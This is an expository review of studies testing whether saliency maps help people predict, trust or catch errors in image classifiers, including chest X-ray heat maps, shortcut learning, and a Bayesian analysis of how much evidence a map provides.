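In HIVE's main test, the distinction task, participants saw one photograph with four candidate classes, each with its own explanation, and chose the class they thought was correct. They couldn't accept every explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, the researchers also asked participants which class the model had chosen.

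| Method and photographs | Found the correct class, model right | Found the correct class, model wrong | Found the model's choice, model right | Found the model's choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the researchers tested only birds that the model had classified correctly. Participants identified the correct class 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% of the time with ProtoTree.

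The Grad-CAM results for birds suggest that the maps helped participants recognise the model's choice but didn't show whether that choice was right. When the model was right, recognising its choice meant finding the correct bird. When it was wrong, participants still recognised its choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as by guessing, and so picked the wrong bird.

A faithful map need not show whether the classifier's answer is right. A classifier that mistakes one sparrow for another may have relied on the same patch of feathers as when it is right. So these results count against the claim that people can use the maps to catch errors, but they don't show that the maps were unfaithful.

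BagNet's results are more surprising, because the class it chooses is always the one with the most strongly coloured map. Participants only had to pick the reddest of four maps, but they did so about half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

A computer may not do much better at using saliency maps to find errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) built an error detector from a classifier's confidence, then added a measure of how strongly each map concentrated on a relevant region of the chest. They scored the detector by its area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random right answer. Adding the map measure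 never raised that probability by more than 0.011.

### Predicting the answer for a new photograph

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, included a comparison group that saw no maps, which HIVE lacked. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each new photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones from the training data. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in three. Half of the participants saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps for the 12 examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

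People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), or about 8.5 and 7.7 photographs out of 14. The two groups were about equally confident. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so predicting a detection every time would have scored 71.4%, more than either group, though participants couldn't have known this.

Across both groups, participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Since half of them never saw a map, maps can't be the whole reason for their optimism. A habit of saying yes can't fully explain it either, because participants predicted a detection for 63.3% of the animals that the network missed, but for only 46.9% of the photographs in which it detected an animal that wasn't there. They were probably looking for the cat or horse themselves and assuming that the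 network would detect what they saw, as the theory of belief projection predicts.

The small benefit of the maps seems to come entirely from photographs that the network got wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that participants judged 36.7% of the misses and 46.9% of the false detections correctly. Their conclusion instead gives 43.8% and 49.2%, apparently for people with maps. If so, people without maps must have scored about 30% and 45%, while both groups scored about 79% on the correct detections. Yang and colleagues also found that maps helped only with a network's errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they didn't design their study to compare kinds of outcome. They hadn't fully balanced the order of the tasks, and they included no photographs in which the network correctly found nothing.

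They also asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features people named were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline. Without maps, the figure was 54.6%, and people mentioned background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps helped people learn about features the network uses. But they didn't test whether the network depended on the named features, for example by covering the horses' legs, so their data show only that people named different features. The researchers suspect that maps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which have no particular location to highlight.

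In an earlier experiment, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) asked people to predict whether a model that answers questions about photographs would answer correctly, or exactly what it would answer. People got better at this after seeing 50 examples of its answers, but attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and the model's confidence did not help them. This may be because the model's answers followed patterns that are easy to learn from examples. It often answered "2" to questions that began with "How many", and "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana, without making much use of the photograph. A map of one photograph can't show that the model would have given the same answer for most others.

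*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), a follow-up, again found that explanations did not make a VQA model more predictable to people. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that explanations helped people anticipate wrong answers, but it combined several kinds of explanation, so the improvement may not have come from the saliency maps.

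### Where maps help

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with having no explanation. In at least one condition or measure, about 26 of these found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect, with many studies falling into more than one group. Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from these counts, and finds that the results depend mostly on the task.

Maps often helped people with tasks about the model, such as predicting its answers or finding a fault, usually when the model was wrong. They helped less often with tasks about the image, such as naming a bird, and then usually only when the model was right. This makes sense because a strange map can warn someone who is checking a model, but it will mislead someone using the model to find out where to look.

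Besides detecting shortcuts, maps were most consistently useful for teaching people to distinguish similar categories. In two studies, learners who saw the relevant parts highlighted during training did better on a later test. In another study, one kind of map helped experienced chess players choose moves, though two other kinds made their choices worse. Knowing where to look is a large part of solving all these tasks, but it wasn't enough for the two kinds of fox in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

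Müller also criticises studies, including HIVE, that compare maps only with guessing, since that is a very weak comparison. Only about half of the studies she reviewed reported statistical tests of people's performance. Her task-based explanation is convincing, but for several tasks it rests on only two or three studies.

### When people like maps that don't help them

Kares, Speith and colleagues tested whether the same method would come out best in people's ratings, their performance and automatic scores (*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, 2025). They showed 166 graduates in information or communication technology maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with maps, estimated how often the ResNet-50 network classified that class correctly, and judged which of six more photographs it would get right.

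| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best result among seven automatic scores | 2 scores | 4 scores | 1 score |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM led to better accuracy estimates than the other two, but for individual photographs it significantly outperformed only LIME. Its advantage may partly come from the display. The original photograph was clearly visible behind Grad-CAM's colours, faint behind LIME's and absent from the guided backpropagation maps, though participants in all groups could also see the originals separately.

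Kares and colleagues did not include a group without maps. They describe the rate of wrong judgements as only slightly better than chance, which may be too generous. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs in the study were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

They suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. This suggestion is risky because Adebayo and colleagues found that the method's maps hardly changed when they scrambled the network. The automatic scores also predicted people's performance poorly. In the guided backpropagation group, better deletion scores were associated with better accuracy estimates, but better scores on monotonicity, another measure of faithfulness, were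 associated with worse estimates.

So people can be quite satisfied with maps while misjudging almost four photographs in ten. On average, HIVE's participants wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations in low-risk situations, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. Giving up that accuracy would be worthwhile if the explanations let them catch enough errors. But if a classifier got 80 out of 100 birds right, and people judged its answers as they did with Grad-CAM in the agreement task, they would reject about 7 of the 20 wrong answers and 22 of the 80 right ones.

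If people don't reliably prefer the maps that help them, choosing methods by preference will favour attractive maps over useful ones. Researchers still use preferences this way. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people heat maps from four methods, along with the name of the object, and asked which was clearest and most accurate. Participants could judge accuracy only by their own idea of what mattered. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification, but the ratings didn't test whether the students understood the decision.

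*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a task in which people could be wrong. Its 200 participants saw a photograph with at least two objects and had to say which one the map was for, or choose "None of them". This tests whether a map points to the intended object, but not whether the model relied on that object. A map that always outlined the dog for the label "dog" would do well even if the model had used the lawn.

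Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more faithful maps help people more. They showed 200 people wavy curves with heat maps and asked whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The label depended on which of two features, a peak or a valley, had been added to a short stretch of the curve, where it was hard to find among the other bumps. The researchers controlled how much of the highlighted stretch overlapped the one with the added feature, while keeping the colours and general appearance the same. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without it.

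Participants predicted 69.0% of the labels correctly with fully correct maps, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% with maps that were 85%, 70% and 55% correct. Guessing would give 50%. The drop at 85% was too uncertain to count as a real difference, but the two larger drops were clear. Faithfulness therefore mattered, although many people stayed near chance even with fully correct maps, and only 14 of the 51 people who saw those maps could name the peaks or valleys as the pattern. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern.

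Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations, including how well the explanations helped them understand the AI. These ratings correlated with participants' accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and someone using a real saliency map usually cannot know whether it is.

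## Heat maps on chest X-rays

Radiologists have more at stake than most of the people in these experiments, because misreading an image can lead to the wrong treatment. They also know what disease looks like. Software for reading chest X-rays often shows them a saliency map, which doctors usually call a heat map, next to a classifier's finding. According to Chapagai and colleagues, this practice assumes that a reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

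Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that heat maps can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A hot region shows which part of the image influenced the classifier's output, but not which feature there mattered, so the doctor supplies a medical reason.

Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia and the map is red over the lower right lung. The X-ray shows a white haze there, which could be fluid in the air spaces, and the cable of a heart monitor runs across it. The classifier may have responded to the haze, or it may have responded to the cable, because patients on monitors were sicker and more often had pneumonia in the training data. The map fits both explanations, but editing out the cable would help distinguish them. The score should stay high if the classifier depends on the haze alone and collapse if it depends on the cable alone. A doctor who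 has already seen the haze will probably take the map as confirmation that the classifier used it, without running this test.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes the same problem with skin lesions. If the map highlights the lower left of a lesion and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, they will assume the machine used it. If they find nothing suspicious, they can't tell from the map what the machine used. If the region also contains a ruler or a surgical pen mark, they can't tell whether the machine used that or the lesion itself.

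Some evidence suggests that experts judge software this way. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer-staging software, radiologists' confidence rose when one kind of explanation matched what they had observed. It fell when the explanation exposed errors, as it should if an explanation is useful. But a match with the radiologist's observation is weak evidence of how the software reached its answer, because the pneumonia map would match the doctor's view under either reading.

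Researchers also ask clinicians whether maps look right. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. In their judgment, 95% of the maps completely or partly matched the region where they expected the abnormality. All 100 maps came from correct classifications, so the review couldn't show whether maps for incorrect classifications look less plausible.

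### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

A stricter approach is to measure how well the map matches radiologists' outlines of the disease. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) did this for eight attribution methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, using X-rays of pneumonia and of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

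They treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel lies inside the outline. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that are inside the outline, and recall is the share of pixels inside the outline that are highlighted. Plotting precision against recall at every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect map. For comparison, they also scored networks trained to locate the disease and a picture made by averaging the outlines from all the training and validation images. This picture is the same for every patient and involves no classifier.

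| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which applies integrated gradients to whole regions of an image, was the only method that clearly located either disease better than an average map of where that disease occurs. A doctor looking in the usual place would therefore have found the disease at least as well as one following the heat maps from most methods.

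Arun and colleagues also scrambled the classifier's weights from the top down. XRAI failed this test on both sets of X-rays because its maps of the scrambled network remained too similar to the originals. Some of its success at finding disease may therefore come from how it divides the picture into regions. Training also contributed, since XRAI's maps of the trained network matched the outlines better than its maps of a random one. Guided backpropagation passed on both sets, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' original test on ordinary photographs. But the pass mark was different, since a map only had to change by more than the average difference between maps of two different X-rays.

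In their third test, Arun and colleagues compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design. On the pneumothorax images, SmoothGrad's maps had a structural similarity of 0.176, compared with 0.976 for the outlines from two networks trained to locate the disease. They count low repeatability against a method but acknowledge that interpretations need not be the same across models. Two classifiers can be equally accurate while relying on different parts of an X-ray, in which case faithful maps should differ.

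Chapagai and colleagues more recently used a simpler measure, the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline. They tested Grad-CAM with two classifiers on 520 findings from Stanford Hospital. The brightest point was inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a network that processes the image as a sequence of patches. When radiologists marked one representative point for each finding, the point fell inside another group's outline 88.8% of the time. The results depended heavily on the disease. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which are big and always in about the same place. On images from Vietnam, they located 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, a change in the thin lining around the lungs.

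The Stanford team that collected the radiologists' outlines had previously compared seven attribution methods, and all of them located disease less well than radiologists did. The difference was largest for small findings and complicated shapes. The classifier detected pacemakers, tubes and similar devices almost perfectly, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only about a third of the time. That mismatch is hard to explain as a fault in the classifier, which must have been detecting something that nearly always accompanies a device, most obviously the device itself. The team could not determine whether the classifier or the attribution method caused the poor matches.

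An overlap score compares the heat map with what a radiologist would highlight, so it measures the map's plausibility. It cannot establish faithfulness, which is whether the map shows what the model relied on.

Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a drain through the chest wall to let the air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging*, Rueckel and colleagues found that two publicly available pneumothorax detectors were using the drain as a sign of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers performed worse on two large collections of X-rays when the researchers left out the images with drains. This is a serious fault because a detector is most useful for patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, and patients with a drain already have been. The table shows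 how such a detector would score on overlap, assuming that the drain lies mostly outside the outline.

| The network relies on | The map highlights | Overlap with the outline | Is the map faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Collapsed lung | High | Yes |
| Collapsed lung | Drain | Low | No |
| Drain | Drain | Low | Yes |
| Drain | Collapsed lung | High | No |

Researchers who chose attribution methods by overlap would reject the map that reveals the shortcut in favor of the one that hides it. Arun and colleagues mention the drain as a limitation of their study. Their main concern was whether a classifier's map should be used to show doctors where the disease is, and their results are still evidence against doing so. They recommend using networks trained to locate disease instead.

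### Classifiers for COVID-19

During the pandemic, many groups quickly trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) reviewed several of these studies and found that most published heat maps without assessing whether they were valid. Radiologists who examined the maps found that some marked areas outside the lungs and one highlighted the whole image.

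Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee investigated such classifiers in a 2021 study, which they had released as a preprint in 2020. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020), in what appears to be a summary of that preprint, says that the high-performing systems relied on shortcuts in many cases. The researchers had combined explanation methods with generative adversarial networks, which can redraw an image to resemble those of another class. If the redrawn X-ray has a different marker in the corner, for example, that suggests the classifier uses the marker as a shortcut. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes models that took a shortcut of this kind, using the label that shows an X-ray was taken with a portable machine. Staff usually take those X-rays at the bedside of sicker patients.

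A faithful map of such a classifier would highlight the label and get an overlap score of zero. A radiologist would find the map implausible, even though it correctly showed what the classifier relied on. But highlighting outside the lungs does not by itself prove that a classifier relies on the label, since some methods highlight the sharp edges of letters even in an untrained network. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* says that a model with such a map is very likely basing its answer on an improper part of the image. To confirm this, someone would have to cover or swap the labels and see whether the model's answers change.

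Some shortcuts may not be confined to one part of the image. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a pneumonia classifier trained on data from two hospital systems with very different rates of the disease. The network learned to recognise the hospital system, which improved its results on the pooled data but not at a new hospital. Networks could identify the hospital system and even the department almost perfectly. If the clue is the overall contrast or grain of the image, it is present in the lungs too, so a map that highlights the lungs may be faithful and still wrongly suggest that the network relied on signs of pneumonia.

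### Do wrong findings look wrong?

Even if a map does not reveal the classifier's reasons, it might warn a doctor that a particular finding is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the training hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Their error detector, which gained almost nothing from the maps, used this measure of how far a map concentrates on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total score inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

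If the score is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. If the chest fills half of the image and receives 80% of the score, E is 1.6. The researchers then compared E for correct and wrong flags, where a flag is a finding that the classifier reports as present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the classifier and the site.

For the convolutional network, median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. At the training hospital, a randomly chosen correct flag had a higher E than a randomly chosen wrong one 48.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The network's confidence was higher for the correct flag 64.6% of the time. In Hanoi, E was somewhat informative, at 61.8%, but confidence was still better, at 68.5%.

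This change between hospitals also made E risky to use as a warning signal. At the training hospital, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. The researchers had fitted the error detector there, so it treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, findings with more concentrated maps tended to be correct, so adding E made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal comes from a different mix of diseases and errors.

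They also asked what would happen if a hospital in Hanoi kept only half of the convolutional network's flags. There, 56.6% of all its flags were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the half with the highest confidence and 50.3% of the half with the most concentrated maps. At the training hospital, keeping the half with the most concentrated maps was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

For this network, the map's total brightness can't be an independent check on the answer. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the map satisfies Σ M(u, v) = HW × (z − b). Here M(u, v) is the map's value at row u and column v, H and W are its height and width in cells, z is the score for the disease and b is a constant added to that score. The map spreads the score over the image, so only the location of the bright cells can add information. When the network is confident but wrong, the map is still bright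 somewhere, usually in the chest.

E is a crude measure, however. It doesn't capture whether the bright patch is on the wrong lung, which a radiologist might notice, and Chapagai and colleagues did not test any readers. The labels at the training hospital were generated automatically from written reports, so some flags counted as wrong there were probably correct. This is less of a problem at Stanford and in Hanoi, where the labels were a consensus of radiologists.

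### Diagnosing patients with maps

The most direct test of whether maps help clinicians reject wrong advice is a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023). The researchers deliberately gave clinicians some advice with a known bias. Jabbour and colleagues noted that regulators had recently called for explanations to mitigate such errors, although nobody had established that this works.

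Clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that two of the nine cases came without AI advice, to measure how well clinicians did alone. For the cases with AI advice, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the model's predictions with or without image-based explanations.

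Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023). It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the biased models' explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

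The clue was visible, but clinicians still didn't use it well enough to recover. One possible reason is that a map can colour the bones but can't show that their density indicates the patient's age. Another is that Jabbour and colleagues asked for a diagnosis, as doctors' normal work with such a map does, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had just asked their students how the classifier told the animals apart when the students noticed the snow behind the wolves. Jabbour and colleagues' trial used written cases in a survey, though, and clinicians may examine an image more carefully when a real patient depends on it.

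More recent reviews report similar results for maps added to ordinary advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% respectively. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and because the map came last, that gain may include a benefit from seeing the scans repeatedly. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the map, and it doesn't show separately how the neurosurgeons did when the prediction was wrong.

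The same review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous measured understanding, trust and satisfaction in 118 non-experts. Another study surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for trust, but it didn't test their diagnoses. Such ratings are a poor substitute for diagnostic results, since lay readers have liked explanations while accepting most of a classifier's wrong answers.

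*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that covers explanations of every kind, counted 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review also found that explanations of incorrect advice sometimes lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. Defenders of heat maps hope for this effect, but lower trust helps patients only if clinicians then reject the bad advice and still accept the good advice.

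Different types of explanation may also affect doctors differently. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) examined this for chest X-rays. In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University warned that trusting AI could lead doctors to rely on it too much. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, said this is a problem because AI is not always right, and asked developers to consider how each type of explanation affects how much doctors rely on AI.

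Some studies report large improvements with heat maps, but their designs can't show whether the maps caused them. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 scans without Grad-CAM and then the same scans with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster, but they might have improved on a second reading even without the maps. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors recorded a diagnosis and then immediately reviewed the same X-ray with the software's heat map. A doctor who changed their diagnosis may have been responding to the location highlighted on the map or just to the fact that the software had flagged something. Adding a group that saw only the software's answer would separate these two effects.

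### Maps as a warning of gross faults

Defenders of heat maps can accept much of this and still find the maps useful for a more limited purpose. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* argues that they are better at revealing when a model focuses on the wrong thing than at explaining its answers. If a map is centred on a corner label, for example, readers can see the problem without subtle interpretation.

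*Cross-modal triage network* (2026) applies the argument to doctors at work. Its model sorts chest X-rays by urgency and displays its attention weights. In 26.7% of cases in one phase of a clinical audit, the attention fell on pacemaker leads and other hardware instead of the disease. The paper calls this a technical limitation but also a safety benefit, because a clinician who sees a highlighted lead "is instantly alerted to the model's distraction".

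An experiment would have to test whether highlighted hardware alerts clinicians, and Jabbour and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that it does. Clinicians may also come to ignore a warning that appears in a quarter of cases. The warning is useful only if the model is wrong more often when it highlights hardware. If the model's error rate were 10% either way, a doctor who distrusted the highlighted cases would discard good advice for no benefit.

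The argument is stronger for developers, who can look through hundreds of maps before a hospital installs the software, notice that many highlight a label on the X-ray, and then cover the label to see whether the software's answer changes. A doctor with one patient and one map usually can't run that check, but still has to decide whether to trust the answer.

### What a clinical test should measure

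*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) used a design that could separate the effect of a saliency map from the effect of the model's prediction. Three radiologists, two of them still in training, judged whether 160 X-rays showed a pneumothorax, first with the model's prediction alone and then with a map as well. Two real methods produced 140 of the maps, 10 were artificial maps drawn from the true outlines, and 10 were random patterns. If random maps changed the radiologists' answers as much as real ones, the content of the real maps wouldn't explain the changes. The artificial maps show how much even ideal highlighting could help. With only three readers, 10 artificial maps and 10 random ones, the study was too small to measure these effects precisely, and the readers always saw the map second.

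A larger trial could randomly assign doctors to see the advice alone, the advice with its real map, or the advice with a map from another patient. Some of the advice should be wrong, in some cases because of a shortcut that the researchers have confirmed by altering the images. The researchers would need an independent diagnosis for each patient, for example from a CT scan.

They should then report separately how often doctors reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite answer, so the effect of a map on accuracy is

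change in accuracy = e × ΔW − (1 − e) × ΔR

where e is the share of advice that is wrong, ΔW is the increase in how often doctors reject wrong advice, and ΔR is the increase in how often they reject right advice. Suppose a map raises rejection of wrong advice from 30% to 50% and rejection of right advice from 5% to 10% (invented figures). If half of the advice is wrong, accuracy rises by 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points. If only a tenth is wrong, it falls by 2.5 points, because doctors discard more good advice than bad.

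The same map could therefore help in a trial that contains many errors and do harm in a hospital where the software is usually right. Researchers should use a realistic share of errors or publish both rejection rates, so that a hospital can work out the effect for its own patients. Researchers may also need to weight the two kinds of mistake differently, since missing a collapsed lung is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

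## Whether an explanation that nothing could refute is evidence

Outside experiments, doctors rarely test a heat map on a chest X-ray. They check whether it fits the image and move on. Researchers have often done the same. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 interpretations of saliency maps from papers on game-playing agents, and only three came with a further experiment. An untested map might still be evidence for an interpretation, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the map would have looked like if the interpretation were false.

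### From a vague reading to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers relied too much on pictures that made them feel they understood the network, whether or not the pictures represented it correctly. Someone who inspects maps by eye chooses, among other things, which images to show and which attribution method to use, and each choice is an opportunity to favour the result they hope for. Leavitt and Morcos compare this practice to a Rorschach test, which in their view reinforces the researcher's biases. They write that methods whose maps mostly trace edges gave "the answer we wanted to hear".

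They recommend being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels, and show how to strengthen a vague claim in steps. Their example is about single neurons, but the steps also work for saliency maps. Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs, and its maps highlight the side of the chest where the lung has collapsed and where doctors have often inserted a drain.

| Strength | Claim about the network |
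|---|---|
| Very weak | It focuses on the clinically relevant part of the X-ray. |
| Weak | If it uses the collapsed lung, its maps will highlight the collapsed lung. |
| Average | If it needs the edge of the collapsed lung, editing out that edge will lower its score. |
| Strong | If it relies on the edge, editing out the edge will lower its score more than editing out the drain, especially where the map scores the edge highly. If it relies on the drain, editing out the drain will lower the score more. |

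The very weak claim is hard to refute, because "relevant" could cover the lung, the drain or the whole side of the chest. The weak claim names an outcome, but a network that relies on the drain might produce much the same map. The average claim predicts the result of an intervention, though perhaps any edit of that size would lower the score. The strong claim addresses this by comparing two edits, and it includes a rival explanation that predicts the opposite result. Most of the readings in Atrey and colleagues' survey had no more support than the weak claim needs.

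### What a plausible map does to belief

Yang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to describe how readers change their minds after seeing a map. The same rule can show how much they should. Suppose a reader gives the claim that the network relies on the edge of the lung a probability of 0.50. A plausible map, with the right part of the chest in red, has a 0.9 chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 0.85 chance if it is false (all these numbers are invented). After seeing such a map, the reader's belief should be

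(0.9 × 0.50) / (0.9 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.50) = 0.51.

Now suppose the reader predicts that editing out the edge will halve the network's score. This has a 0.9 chance of happening if the claim is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. If it happens, belief should rise to

(0.9 × 0.50) / (0.9 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 0.82.

Both results were equally likely if the claim was true, but the map was much more likely than the intervention result if the claim was false. The chance of each result if the claim was true, divided by its chance if the claim was false, is 4.5 for the intervention and 1.06 for the map. If the map would look the same either way, the ratio is 1 and the map should not change how much we believe the claim, however striking it is.

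More maps help only if they are independent. It would take 27 independent maps with a ratio of 1.06 to outweigh the single intervention. But if the maps look plausible because the attribution method traces edges, the method will trace them on every X-ray, and later maps will add almost no evidence.

Bayes' rule also implies that no claim can be supported by every possible observation. In the example, an implausible map has a chance of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false, so seeing one should lower belief from 0.50 to 0.40. Plausible maps appear 87.5% of the time and implausible ones 12.5%. Weighted by these percentages, the two resulting beliefs average 0.50, the same as the initial belief. The average equals the initial belief whatever the numbers, so if one possible observation would raise belief in a claim, another would have to lower it. No observation can therefore support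 an explanation that no observation could count against.

A reader who makes up an explanation after seeing the saliency map can easily fail to notice that the map could not have refuted it. The reader made the explanation to fit the map, so it would fit whether or not it was true.

Choosing between attribution methods weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose each of five methods has a 0.6 chance of producing a plausible map if the claim is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. One plausible map from a method chosen in advance should raise belief in the claim from 0.50 to 0.67. If the reader instead tries all five and keeps one that looks right, the chance of finding a plausible map is 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.83 if it is false, assuming the methods err independently. Belief should then rise only to 0.54.

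Saliency maps can still be evidence. A map is quite likely to highlight the snow behind a husky if the network relies on snow, and less likely to if it relies on the animal, so such a map can change a reader's mind considerably. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues found that on dog photographs the plain gradient highlighted a planted tag about equally in networks that used it and networks that ignored it. Experiments like theirs are therefore needed to estimate how likely a given map is when the reader's interpretation of it is false, and for most methods and tasks nobody has estimated this.

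In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss how to choose between explanations of the computations inside a network. One property they value is precision, which they define as the expected logarithm of the probability that an explanation gives to the data, if the explanation is true. A precise explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes and rules out others, so a vague reading of a saliency map would score poorly on this measure.

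For example, suppose the brightest part of the saliency map for a dog photograph could be the muzzle, the ears, the whole body or the lawn. The vague reading "the network uses relevant features" gives each a probability of 0.25, so its precision is ln 0.25 = −1.39. The reading "the network uses the muzzle" gives 0.7 to the muzzle and 0.1 to each of the others, so its precision is −0.94. If the muzzle is brightest, the result favours the muzzle reading over the vague one by a factor of 2.8. If the lawn is brightest, it favours the vague reading by a factor of 2.5, but only because the more specific prediction was wrong.

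### Maps as a source of ideas

Defenders of saliency maps can accept all this and say that a map only has to suggest what to test. Leavitt and Morcos agree that an interpretability method doesn't need to test a hypothesis itself. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for stricter statistics in the field but exempts exploratory work.

This defence is sound if somebody then tests the idea, preferably on images other than the ones that suggested it. The test result is then the evidence. A researcher who writes that the map and the intervention "both support" the reading risks counting the map twice, as the source of the idea and as a reason to believe it.

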